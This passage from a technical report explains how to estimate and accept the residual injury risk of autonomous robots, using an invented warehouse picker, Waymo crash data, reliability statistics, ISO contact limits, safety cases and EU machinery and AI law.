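Exposure is how often the hazard comes up in use, and severity is how bad the resulting harm is. In the invented order picker example, the team measures severity in lost working days and arrives at these estimates.

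| Hazard (invented example) | Exposure per million hours | Probability of harm each time | Harmful events per million hours | Days lost per event | Days lost per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walks through the contents of a broken jar | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Someone reaches past the moving arm | 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Someone steps out in front of the moving robot | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 1,200 | 6 |
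| All three | | | 0.905 | | 12 |

A harmful event causes about 13 lost days on average, but collisions with the moving robot, the worst hazard, cause far more. They make up only one in 181 harmful events but half of the risk. In three million hours of operation, the team would expect two or three injuries, with only a 1.5% chance that any of them was a collision. The team would probably record only a few minor injuries and therefore estimate the risk at about half its true value.

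An error in the estimate for the rare hazard would also be hard to notice. If collisions were ten times as likely as the team thinks, harmful events would rise only from 0.905 to 0.95 per million hours, but lost days would rise from 12 to 66. The team should therefore publish the frequency of each class of injury next to the total. Lost days are a crude scale, because the number of days counted for a death is a convention.

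Severity depends partly on what the machine can physically do. Yang, Liu and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, alleged that its robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Severity also depends on what the machine does after the first contact. In another of their cases, a driverless taxi misjudged the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian across a San Francisco street.

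### From unsafe outcomes to injuries

If the hypothetical order picker completes 800 randomly drawn orders without an unsafe outcome, the upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe outcomes is 0.37% per order. At 20 orders an hour, that bound still allows about 75,000 unsafe outcomes in a million hours. If every unsafe outcome hurt somebody, the bound would be about 75,000 times too high to support a target of at most one harmful event per million hours.

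Most unsafe outcomes hurt nobody. A jar that breaks in an empty aisle counts as one, and so does an arm that presses too hard on a shelf. For a moving arm to injure a person, several more things have to go wrong:

harmful events per hour = unsafe outcomes per hour × share with a person in reach × share in which the stop fails × share of contacts that injure

The invented robot could reach its target if a person were in reach in 2% of unsafe outcomes, an independent stop failed in 1% of those, and one in 15 of the remaining contacts caused an injury. Multiplying these by 0.075 unsafe outcomes per hour gives one harmful event per million hours. Each factor needs its own evidence:

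- For the share with a person in reach, the team can record where people are over several weeks, including shift changes and cleaning.
- For the stop, it can trigger the stop 299 times without a failure to support the 1% figure. If the stop uses rated safety components, engineers can also calculate how often it fails, as they do for performance levels.
- For the contacts, it can measure the force and pressure of the arm at its permitted speeds, and compare them with what a hand or a head can tolerate.
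- Field hours provide a check on the product as a whole, including ways of getting hurt that nobody put into the formula.

These shares are easy to get wrong because each applies only to cases where the earlier steps have happened. Someone may be within reach during 2% of all orders, but people nearby block the robot's view and force it to change course. If that makes unsafe outcomes ten times as likely, a person will be within reach in about 17% of those outcomes. The estimate then rises from one harmful event per million hours to more than eight.

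As with the separate bounds for the 16 test cases, the team has to divide the 5% chance of error among the four factors. Each then needs a 98.75% bound, which takes 437 successful stops instead of 299.

The formula covers only the arm. An emergency stop has no effect on a jar that is already falling, and a person may slip on the spilled contents ten minutes after the robot has left. The team therefore has to work through a separate chain of events for each hazard in the risk sum.

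### How many hours without an event

The team could avoid these assumptions by running the robot until the hours themselves support the target. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate, then:

chance of no harmful event in T hours = e^(−rate × T)

The chance of seeing no harmful events in T hours falls to 5% when T is about 3 divided by the event rate. The team therefore needs about 3 million hours without a harmful event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to accumulate those hours. A single harmful event would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or nine and a half years.

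A robot that causes harmful events at a tenth of the permitted rate can still fail this test, because it has a 26% chance of causing at least one in 3 million hours. The test also assumes that the configuration stays the same for six years. If the manufacturer retrains the control model every few months, the team has to argue that hours from the old model still apply to the new one.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about software such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Showing that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours would require running a single machine for about 342,000 years without a failure. Running several separately written versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which would also take too much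 testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their rule of thumb is that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. A robot with 1,000 failure-free hours would therefore have about a 50% chance of another 1,000.

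Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes involving human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

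### Giving credit for earlier evidence

These calculations assume no earlier knowledge of the robot's reliability, but a team usually has some before field testing begins. It may have proofs about the stopping logic, failure data for the brakes, and a good record with an earlier model. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But nobody can honestly specify a full prior for very small rates, and the answer may depend heavily on the prior's details.

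Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by reliability researchers at City, University of London, asks for much less. In one version, the analyst makes a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most a tenth of the target." Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. After a period without harmful events, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth of the target and the other 10% just above the target. The confidence that the robot meets the target is then at least:

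confidence = c × e^(−low rate × T) ÷ (c × e^(−low rate × T) + (1 − c) × e^(−target rate × T))

Here c is the initial confidence, the low rate is a tenth of the target, and T is the number of event-free hours. The table gives the event-free hours needed to reach 95% confidence that the robot meets a target of one harmful event per million hours.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the target | Event-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
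|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 6.5 years |
| 70% | 2.3 million | 4.7 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 1.7 years |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore cut the hours by almost three quarters, while an initial confidence of 50% does not reduce them at all. The reduction depends on whether the initial figure is justified, and there is no formula for deciding whether a set of proofs and tests of individual parts justifies 90% or 70%. The result is also a degree of belief, whereas the earlier bounds describe how often a test method would lead its users to a wrong conclusion.

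If confidence in the invented fleet had risen from 90% to 95% and a harmful event then occurred, confidence would drop to 66% or less. Even in the best case, the 800,000 hours needed are about 20,000 times the 40 hours of testing for the 800 orders.

### Testing rare dangers more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then gives each result less weight to compensate:

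1. The team writes down how often each situation occurs in use.
2. It chooses a test distribution in which the risky situations occur more often.
3. It draws trials from the test distribution and records which ones fail.
4. It gives each failure a weight, adds up the weights and divides by the number of trials.

weight = probability of the situation in use ÷ probability of the situation in the test

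In the invented warehouse, about one order in 1,000 is for a glass jar with somebody within 2 m. Suppose 2% of these orders end unsafely and no others do, so the true rate is 2 in 100,000 orders. With ordinary sampling, the team would need about 500,000 simulated orders to see ten unsafe outcomes. If the team instead simulates these jar orders half the time, it will see about ten unsafe outcomes in 1,000 orders. Each unsafe outcome has a weight of about 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, which equals the true rate of 2 in 100,000.

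The other half of the orders should still come from ordinary use. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues explain in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) that such a mixture limits the weight of any trial, to at most 2 if half the trials are ordinary. Without it, an unexpected failure in a situation that the test rarely included could have an enormous weight. Even with a weight of 2, a single unsafe outcome with a carton would raise the estimate from 0.002% to about 0.2%, because the ordinary orders represent 99.9% of the robot's work.

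Because the weighted results are no longer simple successes and failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive another upper bound, which holds with 95% confidence:

upper bound = weighted average + √(2 × variance × ln 40 ÷ n) + 7 × ln 40 × largest weight ÷ (3 × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of trials, and the variance is that of the weighted results. They tested the method on a simulated car braking behind another. They calculated which starting conditions were safe by assuming strong brakes, then simulated the car with much weaker brakes. Running ten times as many trials brought the bound about ten times closer to the true failure rate with importance sampling, but only about three times closer with ordinary sampling.

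The last term of the bound limits how low a failure rate a small test can establish. With 1,000 trials and a largest weight of 2, that term alone is 1.7%, whereas 1,000 ordinary trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. Reducing the term to one in a million takes more than 17 million trials, which would take a single workstation about 11 months at the speed of Kim's simulated pick-and-place trials. Importance sampling is therefore better for estimating a small failure rate from a modest number of trials than for guaranteeing that the rate is small.

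*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, as it crossed uneven ground. At each step, the simulator sampled bumps and hollows from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. A small neural network, trained on earlier attempts, predicted which combinations were most likely to make the robot fail, and the simulator sampled those more often. Each attempt, or rollout, involved many such samples, so its importance weight was the product of the weights of all its steps.

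He and colleagues estimated from 119,990 rollouts that the robot fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in the same number of rollouts, but the weighted test produced at least 681. They then trained a second control policy on difficult terrain and let the robot switch to it when the predicted risk was high. This lowered the estimate to 1.5 in 10,000, although the robot now failed in 335 rollouts where it had previously succeeded.

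These task failure rates do not measure harm, because getting stuck or running out of time counts as a failure just as a fall does. The estimate also treats all 10,000 terrain shapes as equally common, which may be far from true of any real place. For the order picker, a mistake in the usage distribution would distort the weights and therefore the estimate.

In 50 weighted trials by He and colleagues, a real robot arm tried to put a banana on a plate. The weights were so unequal that the trials gave only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones. The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2 to 16.7%. Importance sampling can help with physical trials, but an estimate from 50 of them is still rough.

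### Failures that the sample leaves out

The weights can correct for a situation being tested too often or too rarely, but not for one that the test distribution gives no chance of selection. Failures in that situation are missing from the average, so more trials will only make the team more certain of a figure that is too low. Situations missing from the description of use, such as jars wet with condensation, cause the same error.

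Giving every terrain shape a small chance of selection solves the problem in theory, but it can persist in practice. In the Go2 study, the simulator still chose 1% of the terrain at random when sampling was weighted towards risky shapes. A shape that the neural network rated harmless could therefore come up about a hundredth as often as under ordinary sampling, and it would have a weight of about 100 when it did.

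Suppose the network is wrong about one such shape, which causes an additional failure in one of every 10,000 ordinary rollouts. This failure has an 89% chance of never occurring in a weighted test of 120,000 rollouts. The estimate will then be too low, with no sign of the error in the results. If the failure occurs once, it adds about 8 in 10,000 to the estimate, more than twice the total that He and colleagues found for the original robot.

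A team can reduce this danger by drawing a larger share of trials from ordinary use and running a separate random test. It can also compare failures in the field with those in the simulation. If a type of failure occurs in the warehouse but never in the weighted test, the estimate omits at least one hazard.

### What a large fleet can show

Driverless taxis have accumulated far more exposure than most robots. Waymo, which operates them in several US cities, published figures in September 2026 for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for its human benchmark. Over that distance, these rates correspond to about 182 crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for the benchmark.

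With that many events, a team can estimate a rate instead of only putting an upper limit on it. The 95% interval for Waymo's injury-crash rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The estimate has also been stable, with the same 82% reduction in Waymo's earlier figures for 170.7 million miles up to December 2025.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the benchmark, which works out to three crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The upper confidence bound for three events over that distance is about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the benchmark's 0.21. The count may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

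Even this fleet is small for estimating the risk of death alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the same distance. The fleet's mileage is close to their figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries.

The 82% figure depends on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

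That last correction comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by location. Without any correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the assumption affects the size of Waymo's advantage but not whether it exists.

An independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports this. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes involving driverless vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the rates per million miles were 1.28 for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

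The 68% and 82% cover different sets of crashes, one those serious enough to report and the other only those with an injury. Teoh and colleagues' method relies on human judgement, and they consider it unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. They also say their results apply only to the vehicles studied. The reduction varies by crash type as well as by city. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

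Empty cars complicate the comparison of injury rates. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty taxi has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver, so Waymo would have fewer injuries per mile even if it crashed as often. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and the number of those crashes depends much less on who is on board.

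Insurers want other data before they price automated driving differently. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, has asked for credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs.

The team behind the hypothetical order picker could not easily copy Waymo's comparison. US states record crashes and miles driven, but a warehouse operator may not know how many hours staff spend picking jars from high shelves, or how many injuries result. The team would have to build its own benchmark or use an absolute target, such as one harmful event per million hours.

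Waymo's record also became available only after its cars had driven all those miles among the public. The company describes the figures as a retrospective check and uses a safety case to assess whether its system is ready for the road. The order picker's team would likewise have to put 100 robots to work to collect 3 million hours, so someone has to decide whether the robots may start while the evidence is still much weaker.

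## Deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable

Before a robot may start work, someone with the authority to decide has to compare the risk estimate with a criterion, sign the decision and answer for it if people get hurt. In the European Union, the manufacturer signs first. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new machinery law, the manufacturer declares that it has demonstrated compliance with the essential health and safety requirements, and thereby takes responsibility for that compliance. A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

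Accepting the remaining risk of the invented order picker takes at least two decisions. Its manufacturer decides whether it is safe enough to sell for the stated domain, and the warehouse operator, as the employer, decides whether to run it unsupervised on the night shift. The cleaner who works near it bears much of the risk but has no formal say in either decision. Even with the same estimate of the risk, the manufacturer and the operator may disagree on whether it is acceptable if they use different criteria.

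### Four criteria

A fixed numerical target, such as one harmful event per million hours, lets everyone know beforehand what counts as passing. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that a worker should face, and 1 in a million as a level that most people would accept. But a low target may be impossible to check before deployment. A team that cannot collect three million hours of evidence has to rely on assumptions, and it may be tempted to adjust them until the estimate meets the target.

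British law also requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The reasoning is that imposing even a small risk is wrong if the employer could cheaply remove it. But the calculation puts a monetary value on injuries, and the company that would pay for the precaution is usually the one that does it.

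Another approach is to require the robot to be no more dangerous than the person or machine it replaces. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving called for a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving. If people already tolerate the old risk, it seems hard to object to a smaller one. But the old risk may be unknown, as it often is in warehouses, or it may be high only because an employer neglected safety. Some people can also face more risk even when the total falls.

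ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in that context. This criterion can cover problems that a rate leaves out, such as a robot that keeps making a mistake any careful worker would avoid. But it is vague, so a company that doesn't write down beforehand what it would consider unreasonable could judge almost any risk acceptable.

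### A robot that passes one test and fails another

The hypothetical team estimated 0.905 harmful events and 12 lost working days per million hours. The order picker would narrowly meet a target of one harmful event per million hours. Whoever sets the target should specify whether it applies to the best estimate or to an upper confidence bound, because a bound based on a few weeks of trials would be far above the target.

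Suppose an engineer then proposes making the robot slow down at blind corners, which would prevent 80% of its collisions with people. Over ten years, 100 robots would work 5 million hours, and the change would save 24 lost days. If the company values a lost day at £1,000, the benefit is £24,000. Suppose the change costs £10,000, including the cost of slower deliveries. This is less than the benefit, so the cost is not grossly disproportionate, and without the change the robot fails the ALARP test even though it meets the target.

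The improvement looks small when measured against the target, because collisions are so rare that preventing most of them lowers the rate of harmful events only from 0.905 to 0.901 per million hours. Lost days, however, fall from 12 to 7.2.

ALARP can also allow a robot that misses the fixed target. At a busier invented site, the same robot might cause 1.3 harmful events per million hours, and the cheapest remaining precaution might cost £2 million and prevent £24,000 worth of harm. That rate is too high for the fixed target, but ALARP would allow the robot to work provided the risk to each person is below the upper limit. The company therefore has to choose its criterion before it sees the estimate. Otherwise, it can pick whichever one the robot passes.

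### Remove the hazard, guard against it, warn of the rest

Machine designers reduce risk by a procedure from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. They define the limits of the machine's use, including foreseeable misuse, then identify its hazards and estimate the risk of each. If a risk is too high, they choose measures in a fixed order:

1. Remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself.
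2. Add guards and protective devices against what remains.
3. Warn users about the risk that is still left, and tell them how to avoid it.

The designers reassess the risk after each measure, because it can create new hazards. For broken jars, the invented team could first ask suppliers for plastic ones or limit how high the robot carries glass. It could then fit a padded tray under the gripper. It would put up signs and train staff to look out for glass only after that.

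The order matters because a warning works only if people notice, understand and follow it every time. A plastic jar protects everybody, including a temporary cleaner who never attended the training. European law prescribes the same order in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (copy published by Certifico), so a manufacturer cannot make up for a missing guard by adding a warning to the manual.

Under ISO 12100, adequate risk reduction includes bringing risks to the lowest practicable level, which is close to ALARP and needs the same judgement about cost. The standard does not set a numerical level of risk at which designers may stop reducing it.

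### How hard a robot may touch a person

ISO first published numerical limits for contact between robots and people in 2016, in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. In 2025, ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, to include the specification's material. The contact limits are now in an annex to Part 2, which covers complete robot applications. The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

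The limits depend on the part of the body and on the type of contact. If the robot clamps a hand against a shelf, the hand can't move away, so the permitted force is lower than for a brief knock. For most parts of the body, the limit for a knock is twice as high. The specification also has a simple formula for turning the force limit into a speed limit:

highest speed = permitted force ÷ √(combined mass × stiffness of the body part)

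combined mass = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ mass of the body part + 1 ÷ effective mass of the robot)

The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. If the invented order picker's arm has 12 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, its effective mass is 8 kg. The speeds in the table follow from the specification's values for the mass and stiffness of each body part.

| Body part | Permitted force when clamped | Permitted force in a brief knock | Highest speed for the invented arm |
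|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 1.37 m/s |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 1.26 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 0.85 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.69 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | No permitted value | None |

The chest and the hand have the same force limits, but the arm may hit a hand at twice the speed, because a hand is light and gets pushed aside. If the arm could hit either, the team has to use the lower speed. The team also has to keep the arm away from people's faces, perhaps by slowing or stopping it when somebody bends down to a shelf.

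The pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. A clamping force of 140 N spread over 2 cm² gives 70 N/cm², well below the limit of about 190 N/cm² for the back of the hand. On a 0.5 cm² corner, the same force gives 280 N/cm², which exceeds it. The team therefore has to measure contacts with the real gripper and goods. It can't use these limits for broken glass, which cuts at much lower forces.

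*SafeVLA-Bench* counted a contact as a violation only above 200 N, so a simulated trial could pass with a force that exceeds these limits for a clamped hand. Even a contact within the limits can still cause harm. The volunteers were healthy adults who expected to be pressed, whereas a light push could make someone fall off a ladder. The formula also covers only the arm. If the whole robot drives into somebody, the mass is much greater. Driverless trucks have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4.

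### Acceptance as an argument that others can attack

A team can meet every contact limit and still have overlooked a hazard. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for autonomous products, written mainly for vehicles without a human driver. It addresses this problem by requiring a safety case, in which the developer states its own criterion for acceptable risk and argues from evidence that the product meets it. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. The argument has to cover the hazards, common mistakes and other topics listed in the standard, unless the developer justifies leaving one out as irrelevant. Assessors who are independent of the development team then look for gaps.

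The developer also has to keep checking the argument after release, using measurements tied to particular claims. In the invented warehouse, the risk estimate assumed that a person is within reach in 2% of unsafe outcomes. If the recorded rate is 10%, that part of the argument has failed, even if nobody has been injured yet. The person who accepted the risk should then restrict the robot or reconsider the decision. Without a measurement tied to that assumption, the team might not question the estimate until someone was injured.

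In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's approach to its own safety case, in which the main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. They divide the hazards into those from the car's hardware and software architecture, those from its driving behaviour and those that arise in running the service. They set criteria for each and review separately how credible the argument and its evidence are. A low average crash rate therefore can't, on its own, make up for an unsafe pattern of behaviour. The paper leaves out most of the evidence, so outsiders can criticise the structure of the argument but can't check whether the car meets the criteria.

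A safety case can also fail because its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. They missed the design faults that caused the fire. This is a good reason to pay some reviewers to look for errors and to let them delay a release when they find one.

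### Risk moved onto particular people

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, objects to accepting a robot or car because its average record is good. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that driverless cars could reduce deaths overall while killing more pedestrians or children. Some people would become safer while others, who had not been asked, would be put at greater risk. He also points out that a good average does not excuse negligence, just as 30 years of careful driving does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light.

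The invented warehouse shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that when people picked the orders, workers lost 30 working days to accidents per million hours. The pickers, who strained their backs and fell off steps, lost 28 of those days, and cleaners and technicians lost the other two. The robots reduce the total to 12 days, which is 60% lower. But the pickers have moved to other jobs, so the cleaners and technicians now lose all 12 days. Their risk is six times as high as before, even though the robots easily pass the test of being no worse than the people they replaced.

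One reply is that delay also harms people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the introduction of driverless cars in the United States. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In the invented warehouse, keeping the robots out would lead to 18 additional lost days per million hours, mostly through injuries to pickers. This harm is serious, but the argument is about totals, so it does not answer the complaint about who gets hurt.

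Another reply is that almost any change makes somebody worse off, so giving every group a veto would block improvements most people would welcome. But Koopman's objection does not require a veto. A company can set a maximum risk for the most exposed group and publish results for each group separately. Waymo's researchers have published some results by group. Over 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than for human drivers, and 82% fewer involving cyclists. On this evidence, Waymo's cars have not shifted risk onto these two groups, but a figure for all pedestrians can't show whether children are as well protected as adults.

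The objection therefore shows that the average is not a sufficient criterion, though it can still be useful. The hypothetical operator could require both a lower total risk and a limit on each cleaner's risk. It could also consult the cleaners before the robots arrive, which drivers can't do with pedestrians. The cleaners may know, for instance, that everybody takes a shortcut behind the shelves at the end of a shift.

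### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work. The regulation covers health and safety, so a CE mark on a robot is not evidence of a high success rate. A robot that packs half its orders wrongly could still comply if its errors are harmless.

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which they must involve an outside body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. If the invented order picker stops for people using a laser scanner with fixed rules, it probably avoids this requirement. A person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse would need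 outside assessment. It is less clear whether the wording covers a detector that the manufacturer trained once and then left unchanged.

The European Commission can add categories to this list, for example when a type of machine presents a serious inherent risk and existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for new technology. Robots that have to balance seem a plausible candidate, because nobody can yet rate their stopping function.

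Legal compliance after an update does not show that a T4 claim still holds, because the law is less strict about updates than the claim is. In the European Union, whoever carries out a "substantial modification" becomes responsible as the manufacturer, but the term covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain additional protective measures. A planned retraining of the grasping model would not count, even though it changes the configuration and so puts the old test results in doubt.

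The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed how the duties apply to robots by removing machinery from the part of the Act that imposes them directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by lawmakers), and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

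An AI component in a robot falls under these duties only if it is a safety component, which the Omnibus defines as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that only plans faster paths would normally fall outside this definition. The order picker's person detector would meet it, and its grasping model might too, if a bad grasp could drop a jar on someone's foot. The AI Act also limits this route to products that need an outside assessment, which would exclude many robots entirely.

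In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but without records nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's specific duties and that the replacement may be weaker.

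EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general health and safety requirements for machines still apply in full. The move adds no delay if the Commission meets its deadline, because the postponed duties would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 anyway. Whether protection becomes weaker depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

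In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards made for the AI Act, and complying with them counts as evidence of meeting the corresponding machinery requirements. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems has appeared. That standard covers the developer's quality management, so it is of little help in deciding how often a person detector can be allowed to fail.

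### Standards still being written

Humanoid and legged robots have even fewer standards of their own. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of an industry guide from September 2026, covers five relevant ISO texts, none of them published when the guide was written. The most important for factories is ISO 25785-1, on the safety of industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It had no announced publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in the final stage of approval. A manufacturer can still sell a humanoid in Europe without these standards, but it must work out for itself how to show that the robot meets the law.

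Performance standards have moved faster. Jin (2026) reports in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* that the first international standard for testing how legged robots move has been published, with tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests let a buyer compare two robots, but a robot that climbs stairs well can still fall on someone when it stops.

China has gone further in setting numbers. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and require a robot to succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to grasp rigid objects, and 85% for fragile or easily deformed ones. E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot innovation centre, which led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls these figures minimum requirements. The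 grasping rates are far too low for a T4 claim. If the invented order picker only just met the 85% requirement, it would fail in about one in seven attempts to grasp a jar.

The speed limit does not guarantee gentle contact either. For a rigid 60 kg robot walking into someone's chest, the contact formula gives a maximum speed of about 0.36 m/s. ISO intended the formula for robot arms, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that a heavy humanoid could stay within the 0.5 m/s limit and still hit too hard.

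In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), they would cover testing, safety governance and methods for grading robots' capabilities, among other subjects. The draft was open for public comment until 23 September. It is a plan for writing standards, so manufacturers cannot yet cite it as evidence that a robot's remaining risk is acceptable.

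## Why the evidence stops at the edge of the domain

Once a company has accepted the remaining risk of the invented order picker, it will probably want to use the robot more widely, perhaps in a second warehouse, with heavier goods or with newer software. Its main evidence is a random sample of 800 orders from the first warehouse, none of which ended unsafely. This result puts an upper bound of 0.37% on the rate of unsafe outcomes there. Researchers call a difference between the conditions tested and the conditions in use a distribution shift. The size and kind of shift determine whether the 800 orders still support any bound.

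### How far a bound can stretch

The simplest measure of a shift is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over all situations of |share in new use − share in the test|

The distance is 0 if every situation is equally common in both and 1 if the two have no situation in common. When each trial has a loss between 0 and 1 (here 1 for an unsafe outcome and 0 for any other), the change in risk can be no larger than the distance:

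risk in new use ≤ risk under the test conditions + distance

Suppose glass jars rise from 5% of orders to 40%, as in the delicatessen's warehouse, and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.35, so the bound rises from 0.37% to about 35%. The formula allows for every additional jar order ending unsafely, even though none of the roughly 40 jar orders in the test did.

If every situation at the new site also occurred in the test, the team can use a second formula:

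risk in new use ≤ risk under the test conditions × largest ratio of new share to old share

Jars are eight times as common in the delicatessen's warehouse, which gives a bound of about 3%. But this formula depends on overlap. If the test had included no jars, the ratio would be infinite. The first formula also fails without overlap, because the distance is then 1 and the risk could be as high as 100%. Tests on dry jars alone are no evidence that a robot can handle wet ones, although it may be able to.

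Both formulas also assume that a given situation is equally dangerous at both sites. If a team compares only the five listed factors, it could calculate a distance of zero between two warehouses even though one has a damp floor. Wang and colleagues derive a bound that separates changes in how often each part of an instruction occurs, changes in how often the parts occur together, and changes in the scenes and movements that accompany a given instruction. The warehouse team could estimate the first two from order records but would have to observe the robot at the new site to learn about the third.

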